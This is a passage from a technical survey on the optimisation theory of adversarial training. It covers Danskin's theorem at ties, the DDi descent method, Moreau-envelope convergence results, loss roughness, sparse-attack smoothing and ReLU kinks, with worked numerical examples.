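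This works only if different images have their kinks in different places. For a linear classifier under a box attack, the term ε‖w‖₁ puts a kink in every image's robust loss wherever a weight is zero, and no amount of data smooths this out. Training is also likely to come near these points, because ε‖w‖₁ has the same form as the lasso penalty, which statisticians use to drive weights to exactly zero.

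A more general difficulty is that "almost everywhere" is a statement about infinitely small steps, and training takes steps of a definite size. In the two-parameter example, start at θ = (0.01, 0). There δ = 1 is the only maximiser, φ is 0.02, and its gradient is (2, 1). After an update with learning rate η the robust loss is

max(0.02 − 5η, −0.01 + η)

The best step size is η = 0.005, which lowers the robust loss from 0.02 to −0.005. Any η above 0.03 raises the loss above its starting value, and η = 0.1 raises it to 0.09. This happens even though θ is not at a tie, the attack is exact and −(2, 1) is a descent direction for the robust loss.

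The same calculation at other starting points shows that an update raises φ whenever the distance of θ₁ from zero is less than a third of the learning rate. For η = 0.1, the bad region is a strip about 0.067 wide around θ₁ = 0, which training can easily hit. The strip narrows as the learning rate falls, and training can still make progress despite it. From (0.01, 0), two more updates with η = 0.1 bring φ down to −0.28. But the corollary is about a single update, so progress over several updates does not show that it holds.

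Averaging over a batch of images helps with exact ties but not with near ties. In the linear classifier with w₂ = 0, PGD leaves δ₂ at a separate random value for each copy of an image. Over 16 copies these values average to nearly zero, so the batch gradient is close to the shortest vector in the hull and the update almost always lowers φ. If w₂ is 0.001 instead, the attacker's best δ₂ is −0.6 for every copy, so averaging has no effect, and any η above about 0.015 raises the robust loss.

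### How different the near-worst perturbations are

Near ties do damage under conditions that one can write down. Suppose that some perturbation δ′ gives a loss that falls short of the maximum by s, and let u be its gradient. After the update, its loss is roughly

φ(θ) − s − η v · u

If v · u is negative and η|v · u| is larger than s, this exceeds the old robust loss. At θ = (0.01, 0), the perturbation δ = −1 falls short by 0.03 and v · u is −1, so the threshold for η is 0.03. The risk of raising the robust loss therefore depends on how close other perturbations come to the maximum, how strongly their parameter gradients oppose v, and the learning rate.

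The perturbations that Mądry and colleagues found by restarting PGD had similar losses, but were about as far apart as two random points in the box, at angles close to 90° to each other. Along the straight line between two of them, the loss dipped by a constant factor in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. This suggests many separate peaks of similar height, unlike the flat edge formed by the linear classifier's maximisers.

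Cevher's lecture slides, *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, present a similar measurement under the heading that optimised perturbations "are typically not unique". He plots the distances between perturbations found from different starting points on the same image, and none is close to zero. The perturbations' losses cluster tightly well above the clean loss, although the whole plot covers only about 0.56 to 0.64.

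These measurements suggest that near ties are common. They do not establish exact ties, because PGD stops at local maxima and two similar losses are rarely identical. They also do not cover v · u, the quantity that matters most. Two perturbations can be far apart as images and still give nearly the same gradient in θ, for example when they differ only in pixels that the network ignores. The gradients for one image and one label may also share a large component, like the second component in the two-parameter example, which is 1 for every δ. If the shared component is large enough, all the dot products are positive and the usual update is still a descent direction.

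### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues, whose paper contains the original refutation of the corollary, proposed to replace the usual update by an approximation to the shortest vector in the hull. They call the method Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, restate it in an appendix. One update goes as follows:

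1. Run the attack M times on each image in the batch, from different starting points, and treat the M results as maximisers.
2. For each m from 1 to M, put every image at its m-th perturbation and compute the gradient of the average loss over the batch. This gives M vectors u₁, …, u_M, each as long as θ.
3. Find weights α₁, …, α_M that are not negative, add up to 1, and make ‖α₁u₁ + … + α_M u_M‖² as small as possible.
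4. Divide the resulting vector by its length and move θ a distance β in the opposite direction.

The third step is a quadratic problem with only M unknowns, whatever the size of the network, because the squared length depends on the vectors only through their dot products. In the two-parameter example, the perturbations 1 and −1 have gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). If the first gradient has weight α, the squared length of the mixture is 9α² − 6α + 2. This is smallest at α = 1/3, where the mixture is (0, 1), the shortest vector in the full hull.

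Raina and colleagues introduce the method with a formula that picks the maximiser with the largest gradient. This rule cannot follow from Danskin's theorem, because the largest gradient in the example is (2, 1), and a step against it raises φ. They later use the formula in step 3 instead.

The first two steps take most of the computing time, and solving the quadratic problem takes very little by comparison. PGD training with k attack steps computes k + 1 gradients per image, k for the attack and one for the update. DDi computes M(k + 1), so with a seven-step attack and M = 3 it computes 24 gradients per image instead of 8. It also has to hold M gradients in memory at once, each with millions of entries for a typical image classifier.

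In a doctoral thesis, Latorre Gomez lists the "first theoretically correct descent method for Adversarial Training" among its contributions. The description fits if the attack finds enough of the right maximisers. At θ = 0 in the two-parameter example, using three random maximisers reduces the chance of a bad step from one half to about 4%, but not to zero, since all three may lie near the same end of the interval. Raina and colleagues refer readers to a theorem by Latorre and colleagues for the conditions under which the computed direction is the steepest one.

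Batches raise a further problem because the restated method uses one set of weights for all the images, whereas the hull for a batch allows different weights for each image. Suppose a batch has two images, each with robust loss max(4θ₁, −2θ₁) + θ₂, and start at θ = 0. On one image the two attack runs find the gradients (4, 1) and (−2, 1), and on the other they find the same gradients in the opposite order. Both batch averages are then (1, 1), so the quadratic problem can only return (1, 1). A step of −η(1, 1) raises the average robust loss from 0 to η, even though the attack found both important maximisers on each image. Separate weights would avoid this, but they would require a separate gradient for every image and every attack run.

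DDi also does not necessarily help with near ties. At θ = (0.01, 0), an exact attack returns δ = 1 every time, so DDi takes the same direction as the usual update and overshoots in the same way. In a deep network, different runs of PGD usually end at different local maxima, so DDi mixes the gradients of perturbations that are only nearly tied. This may well be useful, but Danskin's theorem does not justify it, because the theorem uses only perturbations that attain the maximum.

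### DDi on images

Latorre and colleagues compared DDi with PGD training on CIFAR-10 using a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers. They plotted robust accuracy over 200 passes through the training data. The main comparison used a setting their theory covers, with smooth activation functions instead of ReLU and no batch normalisation or momentum.

ReLU is omitted because it has a kink, so g is not smooth in θ. Batch normalisation is omitted because it rescales the signals inside the network using their mean and variance over the current batch. This makes the loss on one image depend on the perturbations of all the others, so the attacker's problem no longer splits into one problem per image. Momentum is omitted because it adds a running average of earlier updates to the current one, and the combined step may not be a descent direction even if the current direction is.

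In this setting, robust accuracy rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and training was more stable. Latorre and colleagues do not claim a higher final accuracy in their abstract. The faster start could come from better directions or from longer steps alone, since DDi divides by the length of the gradient and so takes a step of length β even where the gradient is small. Separating the two effects requires a PGD run with the same normalisation.

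Latorre and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component at a time. Cevher, a co-author, shows its curves for both methods with ReLU alone, with ReLU and momentum, and with ReLU and batch normalisation. PGD training still did better with ReLU and batch normalisation, and they wrote that "current theory is unable to explain this". Cevher went further in the 2023 lecture, telling students that in practice the lack of descent "does not seem to matter".

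That concession comes from someone who helped to refute the corollary, and it fits the rest of the evidence. The refutation shows that the usual update can raise the robust loss, but not that this happens often in real networks or does lasting harm. To find out, one would have to measure the dot products between the gradients at near-worst perturbations during training, or evaluate the robust loss with a strong attack just before and just after single updates. The comparison of final accuracies mixes these effects with many others, including the step length and how each method interacts with batch normalisation.

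### DDi on text

Raina, Cevher and colleagues later tried DDi on text classifiers. Attacks on text change words or letters, and searching over such changes at every training step is slow. During training they therefore used PGD to perturb the embeddings, the vectors that represent words in the network. Their main network was DeBERTa, a language model that they trained to classify text. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film reviews to be labeled positive or negative, DDi at first seemed to work extremely well. Accuracy under PWWS, which replaces words, rose from 20.4% with ordinary training to 61.1%. Under DeepWordBug, which changes letters, it rose from 20.1% to 66.7%.

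Most of this gain was not real. The DDi network's average confidence was 99.97% on clean reviews and 99.91% on attacked ones. The attacks decide which words to change by measuring how much each one affects the predicted probabilities. If these probabilities are all close to 100%, the measurements are mostly noise. Raina and colleagues checked this by deliberately making an ordinary network overconfident. The attacks' ranking of words by importance then had a correlation of only about 0.28 with the original ranking.

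An attacker can get round this with temperature calibration. The network computes a score for each class before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the attacker divides all the scores by a constant, the temperature. This never changes which class comes out on top, but it makes the probabilities less extreme, so the attack can see which words matter. The attacker then uses the altered reviews against the original network. Raina and colleagues chose the temperature that best fitted the probabilities to a set of labelled reviews:

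| Training method (accuracy in %) | Clean reviews | PWWS | PWWS, calibrated | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| PGD | 88.2 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| PGD with normalised gradients | 88.6 | 64.5 | 25.2 | 67.0 | 25.7 |
| DDi, 3 attacks of 3 steps | 87.9 | 61.1 | 23.1 | 66.7 | 22.9 |
| DDi, 3 attacks of 5 steps | 87.9 | 55.5 | 31.1 | 61.7 | 32.9 |
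| DDi, 5 attacks of 5 steps | 87.7 | 50.6 | 28.1 | 54.0 | 28.0 |

After calibration, the main DDi network was slightly less accurate under attack than the one trained with plain PGD. The overconfidence came from step 4 of the method, which divides by the gradient's length. When Raina and colleagues removed this division, the DDi network's average confidence on attacked reviews fell to 86.2%, about the same as for ordinary training. When they added it to PGD, they got the same illusion of robustness without any search for a better direction. The early lead on CIFAR-10 needs to be checked with this kind of control, though a result on text does not establish what happened on images.

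DDi compares better with PGD when its attacks are longer. The PGD networks in the table also trained against a five-step attack, and DDi with three attacks of five steps beat the normalised PGD network by about 6 points under PWWS and 7 under DeepWordBug. This advantage is uncertain because the DDi runs had spreads of 4.6 and 6.3 points. DDi also computed three times as many attacks.

Using more maximisers did not bring a further gain. Going from three attacks to five lowered calibrated accuracy by 3 to 5 points when each attack had five steps. With seven steps, it lowered accuracy by about a point under PWWS and raised it by about a point under DeepWordBug. Going from three steps to five, with three attacks, had raised calibrated accuracy by 8 to 10 points. These results suggest that searching longer for each perturbation helped more than collecting more of them.

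## Convergence without descent at every step

A run of adversarial training can lower the robust loss φ even if some updates raise it. In the two-parameter example, φ(θ) = max(2θ₁, −θ₁) + θ₂ and all perturbations tie at θ = (0, 0). If the attack returns δ = 1 whenever there is a tie and η = 0.1, the first update from (0, 0) moves θ to (−0.2, −0.1) and raises φ from 0 to 0.1. δ = −1 is the only maximiser there and its gradient is (−1, 1), so the next two updates take θ to (−0.1, −0.2) and (0, −0.3), and φ falls to −0.1 and then to −0.3. The perturbations now tie again and the cycle repeats.

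Each cycle of three updates lowers φ by 0.3. Three updates along the steepest descent direction, −(0, 1), would lower it no further. Both gradients have 1 as their second component, so θ₂ falls by 0.1 with every update, while θ₁ moves back and forth between −0.2 and 0.

For convex functions there is a classical explanation of why such runs make progress, which tracks the distance to a better point instead of the value of φ. Let z be any point with a lower robust loss than θ, and let v be a subgradient at θ. After a step the squared distance to z is

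‖θ − ηv − z‖² = ‖θ − z‖² − 2η v · (θ − z) + η²‖v‖²

By the subgradient inequality, v · (θ − z) ≥ φ(θ) − φ(z), so the step brings θ closer to z whenever η is below 2[φ(θ) − φ(z)] / ‖v‖². In the example, take z = (0, −1), where φ is −1. The threshold at the origin is then 0.4, and the first update shortens the distance to z from 1 to 0.92 even though it raises φ.

A neural network's loss is not convex in θ, so the subgradient inequality can fail. If the loss is smooth, a weaker inequality still holds and is enough to prove a form of convergence.

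### Weak convexity

A function φ is ℓ-weakly convex if φ(θ) + (ℓ/2)‖θ‖² is convex. Suppose that for every perturbation δ in S the gradient ∇θ g(θ, δ) is ℓ-Lipschitz in θ, which means that moving θ a distance r changes the gradient by at most ℓr. Then φ is ℓ-weakly convex. The proof has two steps:

1. Fix δ and add (ℓ/2)‖θ‖² to g(θ, δ). This adds ℓθ to the gradient. Between θ and θ′, the gradient of g can turn against the direction of travel by at most ℓ‖θ′ − θ‖, and the added term makes up for exactly that much. The slope of the sum along any line therefore never decreases, so the sum is convex.
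2. The term (ℓ/2)‖θ‖² does not depend on δ, so φ(θ) + (ℓ/2)‖θ‖² is the maximum over δ of these convex functions. A maximum of convex functions is convex.

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan state this as a known fact in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019). It holds even if g is not concave in δ and S is not convex. It also holds when several δ attain the maximum, because taking a maximum creates only upward kinks, where the slope jumps up as in |θ|, and convex functions can have such kinks.

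An inexact attack can be covered in the same way. Let δ̂ be a perturbation whose loss is within e of the maximum, and let v = ∇θ g(θ, δ̂) be the gradient that the trainer uses. For every θ′,

φ(θ′) ≥ g(θ′, δ̂)
≥ g(θ, δ̂) + v · (θ′ − θ) − (ℓ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²
≥ φ(θ) − e + v · (θ′ − θ) − (ℓ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

The first line holds because the attacker may still use δ̂ at θ′. The second follows from the Lipschitz gradient, and the third from the accuracy of the attack.

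In line 4 of the argument for adversarial training, this inequality replaces Danskin's theorem as the link between the gradient at a fixed perturbation and the robust loss. It uses only the easier half of the theorem's proof, that a perturbation allowed at the old parameters is still allowed at the new ones. It holds at every θ, whether or not several perturbations tie for the maximum loss.

The inequality bounds φ only from below, so it does not imply that a step along −v lowers φ. It does imply that if a nearby θ′ has a robust loss lower than that of θ by clearly more than e, then −v makes an angle of less than 90° with the direction from θ to θ′, so a short enough step along −v brings θ closer to θ′. This is the convex argument restricted to nearby points.

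### The Moreau envelope

To turn this into a convergence theorem, one needs a quantity that shrinks along the run. The gradient of φ will not do. For |θ|, the slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the minimum. With η = 0.1 and a start at 0.05, the updates jump between 0.05 and −0.05 for ever, and the slope never gets smaller. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges at the rate O(k^(−1/4))*, point out that the gap between φ and its minimum need not shrink to zero either. They measure progress with the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of φ:

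φ_λ(θ) = min over θ′ of { φ(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / (2λ) }

The envelope is the lowest value one can reach from θ when moving away has a quadratic cost. If φ is ℓ-weakly convex and λ is below 1/ℓ, a single point θ̂ attains this minimum, and the envelope has a gradient everywhere, equal to (θ − θ̂)/λ. When this gradient is no longer than some tolerance τ, three things follow:

- θ̂ lies within λτ of θ.
- φ(θ̂) is no higher than φ(θ).
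- φ has a subgradient of length at most τ at θ̂. For a weakly convex function, a subgradient is any v that satisfies the inequality above with e = 0.

So θ is close to a nearly stationary point, though it may not be nearly stationary itself. For |θ| with λ = 1, the envelope is θ²/2 near zero. Its slope at θ = 0.05 is 0.05, which is small because the minimum is near.

In the two-parameter example with λ = 1, the envelope is θ₁²/2 + θ₂ − 1/2 as long as θ₁ lies between −1 and 2. It falls at every update, including those that raise φ:

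| Update | θ | Robust loss φ | Moreau envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | (0, 0) | 0 | −0.500 |
| 1 | (−0.2, −0.1) | 0.1 | −0.580 |
| 2 | (−0.1, −0.2) | −0.1 | −0.695 |
| 3 | (0, −0.3) | −0.3 | −0.800 |
| 4 | (−0.2, −0.4) | −0.2 | −0.880 |

In their longer paper, *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions* (2018), Davis and Drusvyatskiy describe a family of methods as approximate descent on the envelope. They call it surprising that this works, since the methods never compute the envelope.

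### The theorem for inexact attacks

The calculation for one update is short. Write ψ for the envelope with λ = 1/(2ℓ), and let L be an upper bound on the length of the gradients. From the new parameters θ − ηv one can still move to the old θ̂, so

ψ(θ − ηv) ≤ φ(θ̂) + ℓ‖θ − ηv − θ̂‖² = ψ(θ) + 2ηℓ v · (θ̂ − θ) + η²ℓ‖v‖²

The inequality for inexact attacks, with θ̂ in place of θ′, bounds the middle term. Weak convexity also guarantees that φ(θ) exceeds φ(θ̂) by at least (3ℓ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖². Together they give

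ψ(θ − ηv) ≤ ψ(θ) − (η/2)‖∇ψ(θ)‖² + 2ηℓe + η²ℓL²

The envelope therefore falls at every update for which ‖∇ψ(θ)‖² is above 4ℓe + 2ηℓL². Adding up T + 1 such inequalities, with a constant learning rate η = γ/√(T + 1), yields the theorem of Jin and colleagues for gradient descent with a maximisation oracle. An oracle here is any procedure that always returns a perturbation within e of the maximum. If θ̄ is a point drawn at random from the run, then

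E‖∇ψ(θ̄)‖² ≤ 2 [ψ(θ₀) − min φ + ℓL²γ²] / (γ√(T + 1)) + 4ℓe

Without the last term, this is the earlier bound of Davis and Drusvyatskiy, which also covers gradients computed on random batches of any size. The squared gradient shrinks like 1/√T, so the number of updates needed to reach tolerance τ is proportional to τ⁻⁴, and halving the tolerance takes 16 times as many updates. The stochastic gradient method has the same dependence on τ for smooth functions, as Davis and Drusvyatskiy note, so the kinks that the attacker creates do not worsen this worst-case dependence.

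The term 4ℓe does not shrink with longer training or a smaller learning rate. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the envelope gradient is at most about 2√(ℓe), so making the attack 100 times more accurate improves the guarantee by a factor of 10. A better proof could not remove the square root. For example, suppose the attacker has two perturbations, one with loss 0 for every θ and one with loss 0.02 + 0.2θ. At θ = 0, the first is within 0.02 of the maximum and has zero gradient. If the attack returns it, training stops there, although φ has slope 0.2. With ℓ = 1, the envelope also has slope 0.2, close to the guaranteed upper bound of about 0.28.

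Applying the theorem to a real network requires a bound on e at every update, and nobody has such a bound for PGD on a deep network. It also requires finite ℓ and L, which even a smooth network lacks if its weights can grow without limit. For example, for two weights a and b in series with loss log(1 + exp(−ab)), the second derivative with respect to a is b²/4 at a = 0, which grows without limit as b grows. Davis and Drusvyatskiy's version allows a projection after each update, which can keep the weights in a ball, where ℓ and L are finite.

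Even then, the theorem gives no upper bound on φ at the nearby stationary point. It also applies to an iterate chosen at random from the run, while practitioners normally keep the last network or the one that does best on held-out images.

### What concavity in the perturbation adds

Most of the min-max literature assumes, in place of an oracle, that g is concave in δ and that S is convex. Every local maximum is then a global one, so gradient ascent can serve as the oracle. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019) show in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* that under strong concavity, when the loss curves downwards in δ at a rate of at least μ, gradient ascent gets within e of the maximum in a number of steps proportional to κ log(ℓD²/e), where κ = ℓ/μ and D is the diameter of S. The trainer can therefore choose the error e. Strong concavity also makes the maximiser unique,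 so φ has a gradient everywhere and line 4 of the original argument is correct.

Concavity also allows methods that take a single ascent step for each descent step. For smooth losses that are concave in δ, such single-loop methods need about τ⁻⁴ iterations, and the best methods with three nested loops need about τ⁻²·⁵, according to *Doubly Smoothed Optimistic Gradients* (Zheng, So and Li, 2025). Their method achieves the τ⁻⁴ rate with the same step sizes for several classes of problem.

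These rates often refer to a different notion of stationarity, which requires the pair (θ, δ) to be stationary for both players. This notion can be misleading without concavity. Jin and colleagues give the example g(θ, δ) = 0.2θδ − cos δ. If δ ranges from −2π to 2π, φ has its minimum at θ = 0, where δ = π and δ = −π both maximize the loss. The gradients in θ there are 0.63 and −0.63, so neither pair is stationary. The only stationary pair is (0, 0), but δ = 0 is the attacker's worst choice at θ = 0 because it minimizes the loss.

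Adversarial training does not satisfy the concavity assumption even for a linear classifier, whose logistic loss is convex in δ. Zheng and colleagues allow a weaker substitute, a one-sided Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz (KŁ) condition, which requires the size of the attacker's gradient, corrected for the boundary of S, to be at least a constant times a power of the gap to the maximum. Any point where that gradient is zero must therefore be a global maximum. This is implausible for deep networks, because Mądry and colleagues' PGD runs stopped at many local maxima, and any of these with a loss even slightly below the highest violates the condition.

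### Downward kinks and non-smooth losses

The assumption of a Lipschitz gradient in θ excludes ReLU networks, and for them weak convexity itself can fail. For example, the function −|θ| is not weakly convex. Its slope drops from 1 to −1 at zero, and adding (ρ/2)θ² cannot remove the drop for any ρ, because the added slope, ρθ, is continuous. The slope of a convex function never drops, so the sum is not convex. The Moreau envelope of −|θ| has no gradient at zero, because λ and −λ both attain the minimum that defines the envelope there.

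A single ReLU can produce such a kink in a robust loss. Let the image be one pixel x = 1, the score max(0, θ(x + δ)) and the loss log(1 + exp(−score)), and let the attacker change the pixel by up to 0.3. For negative θ, the score is zero whatever the attacker does, so the robust loss φ is log 2. For positive θ, the attacker darkens the pixel, and φ is log(1 + exp(−0.7θ)). The slope of φ drops from 0 to −0.35 at θ = 0, so φ is not weakly convex. The theorem for inexact attacks therefore does not cover the ReLU networks of Mądry and colleagues. It could cover the networks of Bartoldson and colleagues, which use the smooth SiLU unit, if their weights were bounded.

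Shi and Luo (2026), in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, also give ReLU networks as a case where weak convexity can fail, and prove convergence without it. They assume that the loss is Lipschitz in θ and δ together and concave in δ, but it may have kinks in both. They replace the Moreau envelope with Goldstein's criterion, which a point meets if some weighted average of the gradients within a radius r is shorter than τ. Their algorithms use only values of the loss at randomly shifted points. According to Shi and Luo, a 2026 result by Masiha and colleagues also avoids weak convexity but requires smoothness in δ, which a ReLU network does not have.

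*A Retraction-Free Method for Nonsmooth Minimax Optimization over a Compact Manifold* (Aybat, Hu and Deng, 2025) allows kinks only in a regularisation term that depends on δ alone. θ must lie on a smooth compact surface, such as the set of matrices with orthonormal columns. The loss must be concave in δ or satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which is the KŁ condition with exponent 1/2.

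| Result | Assumptions on the loss in θ | Assumptions on the loss in δ | Cost of reaching tolerance τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Lipschitz, with Lipschitz gradient | none, but an oracle with error e | τ⁻⁴ updates, down to about 2√(ℓe) |
| Zheng and colleagues | smooth | smooth, and concave or KŁ | τ⁻⁴ if concave, τ⁻² to τ⁻⁴ if KŁ |
| Aybat and colleagues | smooth, θ on a compact surface | concave or PL, kinks in the regulariser | τ⁻⁴ or τ⁻³ if concave, τ⁻² if PL |
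| Lin and colleagues (2025), as listed by Shi and Luo | Lipschitz and weakly convex | concave or strongly concave | τ⁻⁸ if concave, τ⁻⁶ if strongly concave |
| Shi and Luo, criterion applied to φ | Lipschitz | concave or strongly concave | r⁻⁵τ⁻⁸ if concave, r⁻³τ⁻⁶ if strongly concave |

The tolerances refer to different criteria, so the methods cannot be ranked by their rates. The computation required by Shi and Luo's methods also grows with the number of parameters. Their less demanding method, which looks for a stationary pair, needs a number of loss evaluations proportional to the cube of the dimension, or 10²¹ for a network with ten million parameters. Every result except that of Jin and colleagues places a condition on how the loss depends on δ that deep networks are not known to satisfy.

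### Why the robust loss is rough

A weakly convex function can have very sharp upward kinks. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, bounded how sharp they can get when g is smooth. Suppose that the gradient ∇θ g changes at a rate of at most L₁ as θ moves and at most L₂ as the input moves. Then

‖∇φ(θ) − ∇φ(θ′)‖ ≤ L₁‖θ − θ′‖ + 2εL₂

The first term comes from changing θ to θ′ while holding the perturbation fixed. The second comes from then switching to the worst perturbation at θ′, which is at most 2ε from the previous one because both have size at most ε. The second term does not vanish as θ′ approaches θ, because even an arbitrarily small change in θ can make the worst perturbation jump.

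A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of the paper pointed out that an upper bound doesn't show that a jump can occur unless some function attains the bound. The paper's own illustration attains it. With x = 1 and loss log(1 + exp(θx)), the robust loss is log(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|)). At θ = 0 its slope jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2, a difference of ε, which equals 2εL₂ because L₂ is 1/2 at that point. For ε = 0.6 the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8. For ε = 1.2 they are −0.1 and 1.1, so θ = 0 is now the minimum and the best classifier ignores its input. Liu and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers with three or more classes, in which setting all weights to zero minimises the robust loss once ε is large enough.

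A second theorem shows that, for any γ ≥ 2, the probability that ‖∇φ‖ exceeds γεL₂ is eventually below 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4), which is one third for γ = 4. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gradients do not vanish and that nobody can guarantee convergence to a critical point. The first conclusion does not follow from an upper bound, though it is true in some cases, such as |θ|. The second is too pessimistic, because their assumptions make φ Lipschitz and weakly convex and their learning rate is proportional to 1/√T, so Davis and Drusvyatskiy's theorem applies if the attack is exact. The gradient of the envelope then tends to zero, and the run approaches stationary points even if it keeps jumping across a kink.

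Experiments by Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different values of ε. The gradient over the last 2,000 updates was almost zero after ordinary training and grew with ε, as did the curvature of the loss at the end of training. Early in training, by contrast, the gradients were small when ε was large, and the network was slow to leave its starting region.

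To test whether jumping perturbations cause the roughness, they moved the parameters of a trained network a short way in two opposite directions and ran PGD at both points. Along a random direction, the two perturbations were nearly the same and the robust error did not change. Along the direction of greatest curvature, the perturbations were much less alike and the error rose sharply. This is what the explanation predicts, but it does not establish the cause, because moving the parameters in the most sensitive direction changes the network's behaviour most and could alter the perturbations for that reason alone.

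Their remedy is to start training with a small ε and raise it to the target. On CIFAR-10, under a 100-step attack that tunes its own step size, a linear increase reduced the robust error of ResNet-18 from 57.3% to 55.7%. Restarting the schedule twice and combining the three resulting networks reduced the error to 50.3% with a constant ε and 49.7% with the linear increase, so most of the gain came from the restarts and the combination. The same reviewer judged that the paper slightly overstated the benefit of the schedule.

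### Smoothing the loss for sparse attacks

The roughness should be worse when allowed perturbations can be further apart. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, studied an attacker who may change only a few pixels, but by any amount, which makes S non-convex. On CIFAR-10, two perturbations that each rewrite 120 pixels can be 26.8 apart in Euclidean distance, compared with 3.5 for opposite corners of the usual box with ε = 8/255.

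Their bound on the jump in the gradient also contains a constant that remains even when the perturbation does not change, so the bound alone is weak evidence of roughness. Their measurements are stronger evidence. They compared the parameter gradient after a one-step attack with the gradient after a much longer attack. The average distance between the two gradients was 15.8 for attacks on a single pixel and below 0.001 for the box and two other convex sets. Part of this difference may come from the networks, because training had collapsed only for the one trained against sparse attacks.

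In this collapse, known as catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to resist the weak attack used in training but not stronger ones. A network trained with a 20-step attack kept 36.2% accuracy against a strong set of attacks that could change 20 pixels, while one trained with a one-step attack kept 0.0%. Zhong and colleagues found that the one-step attack chose the wrong pixels, so methods that only adjust the size of the perturbation did not help.

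They tried two ways of smoothing the loss. A trade-off loss mixes the clean loss with the robust loss in proportions 1 − α and α, and since the clean loss of a smooth network has no kinks, every jump in the gradient shrinks by a factor of α. Soft labels replace the single correct label with a set of probabilities, here an average of the network's own earlier predictions, which lowers their bound on how fast the loss can change with θ. The TRADES loss combines the two ideas by using the network's prediction on the clean image as the label for the attacked one. The table gives accuracy against the strong attacks after one-step training, with and without random noise on the training images:

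| Loss (accuracy in %) | Alone | With noise | With soft labels | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust loss | 0.0 | 0.3 | 29.3 | 43.8 |
| Trade-off loss | 2.6 | 17.5 | 30.3 | 39.2 |
| TRADES loss | 31.0 | 46.9 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| TRADES loss, also used by the attack | 55.4 | 55.9 | 59.4 | 62.6 |

Smoothing the gradient does not explain these results well. The trade-off loss is the method that provably shrinks the jumps, yet it reached only 2.6% on its own. Adding soft labels to the plain robust loss raised the result to 29.3%, although soft labels have no effect on the jumps in Zhong and colleagues' theory. Soft labels also reduce ordinary overfitting, which may account for some of their benefit. The large difference between the last two rows in the first column comes from changing the attack, not from a smoother loss.

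The practical gain is still clear. The best one-step method reached 63.0% after 50 minutes of training. Training with the TRADES loss, a 20-step attack and the same additions reached 65.5% after 5 hours and 22 minutes. The one-step method also worked on other architectures, raising the accuracy of a small ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, from 0.8% to 78.6% and that of a small Swin Transformer from 0.1% to 58.9%.

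## ReLU kinks and the argument that they have measure zero

Danskin's theorem and the convergence theorem for inexact attacks both require the loss to have a continuous gradient with respect to θ, and networks with ReLU or max-pooling units do not meet this requirement. The argument that this problem can be ignored because the kinks have measure zero is reasonable for ordinary training, but it fails when an attacker chooses the input.

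### Where the kinks are

A ReLU unit in the first layer has its kink at z = 0, where z = w · (x + δ) + b, with weights w and bias b. The condition z = 0 defines a hyperplane in parameter space when the input is fixed, and a hyperplane of perturbations in input space when the parameters are fixed. In deeper layers, these surfaces bend wherever they cross the kink of an earlier unit. Max-pooling adds kinks of the same kind, since max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b).

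In input space, the kinks divide S into flat-sided pieces. Within each piece, every ReLU unit stays either on or off, so the network's scores are a linear function of δ plus a constant.

### Why volume is the wrong test

A set has measure zero if it has no volume, like a line in a plane. A point drawn from a continuous distribution lands in such a set with probability zero, which is why Mądry and colleagues wrote that "we will never encounter the problematic points". In ordinary training the images stay fixed and the initial weights are random, so there is little reason for z to be exactly zero on any image.

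But the attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss, not at random. If each θ has a single worst perturbation, the pairs (θ, δ) in which δ is the worst perturbation for θ also form a set of measure zero, and that set could lie entirely inside the set of kinks.

In a ReLU network, there is reason to expect the worst perturbation to lie on a kink. Within each piece of S, the scores are a linear function of δ plus a constant, and cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so the loss is convex in δ. A convex function on a bounded, flat-sided set attains its maximum at a corner. If S is a box, each corner of a piece is either a corner of the box, where every pixel value is at its limit, or a point on a kink. So if the worst perturbation is unique and leaves even one of the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image short of its limit, it lies on a kink.

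The loss can have a maximum at a kink only if its slope drops along a line through the kink. This happens when the ReLU unit's output lowers the loss. When the output raises the loss, the slope jumps up at the kink, and the attacker can always increase the loss by moving to one side.

### A network with its worst input always on a kink

The smallest example has one parameter θ and one input δ between −1 and 1. The score for the correct label is

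h(θ, δ) = (δ − θ) + 2 max(0, θ − δ) = |δ − θ|

and the loss is log(1 + exp(−h)). The attacker wants the lowest score. For any θ between −1 and 1, the best choice is δ = θ, which gives a score of 0 and a loss of log 2, about 0.693. This maximiser is unique, and it lies on the kink for every θ in that interval. The robust loss φ is constant there, so its gradient is zero.

Backpropagation, the chain-rule procedure that computes gradients in neural networks, needs a value for the slope of ReLU at zero, and software normally uses 0. At δ = θ, the slope of h in θ is then −1. The slope of the loss in h is −1/2, so backpropagation returns a θ-gradient of 1/2. Using a ReLU slope of 1 at zero would give −1/2 instead, and only a ReLU slope of 1/2 would give the correct gradient.

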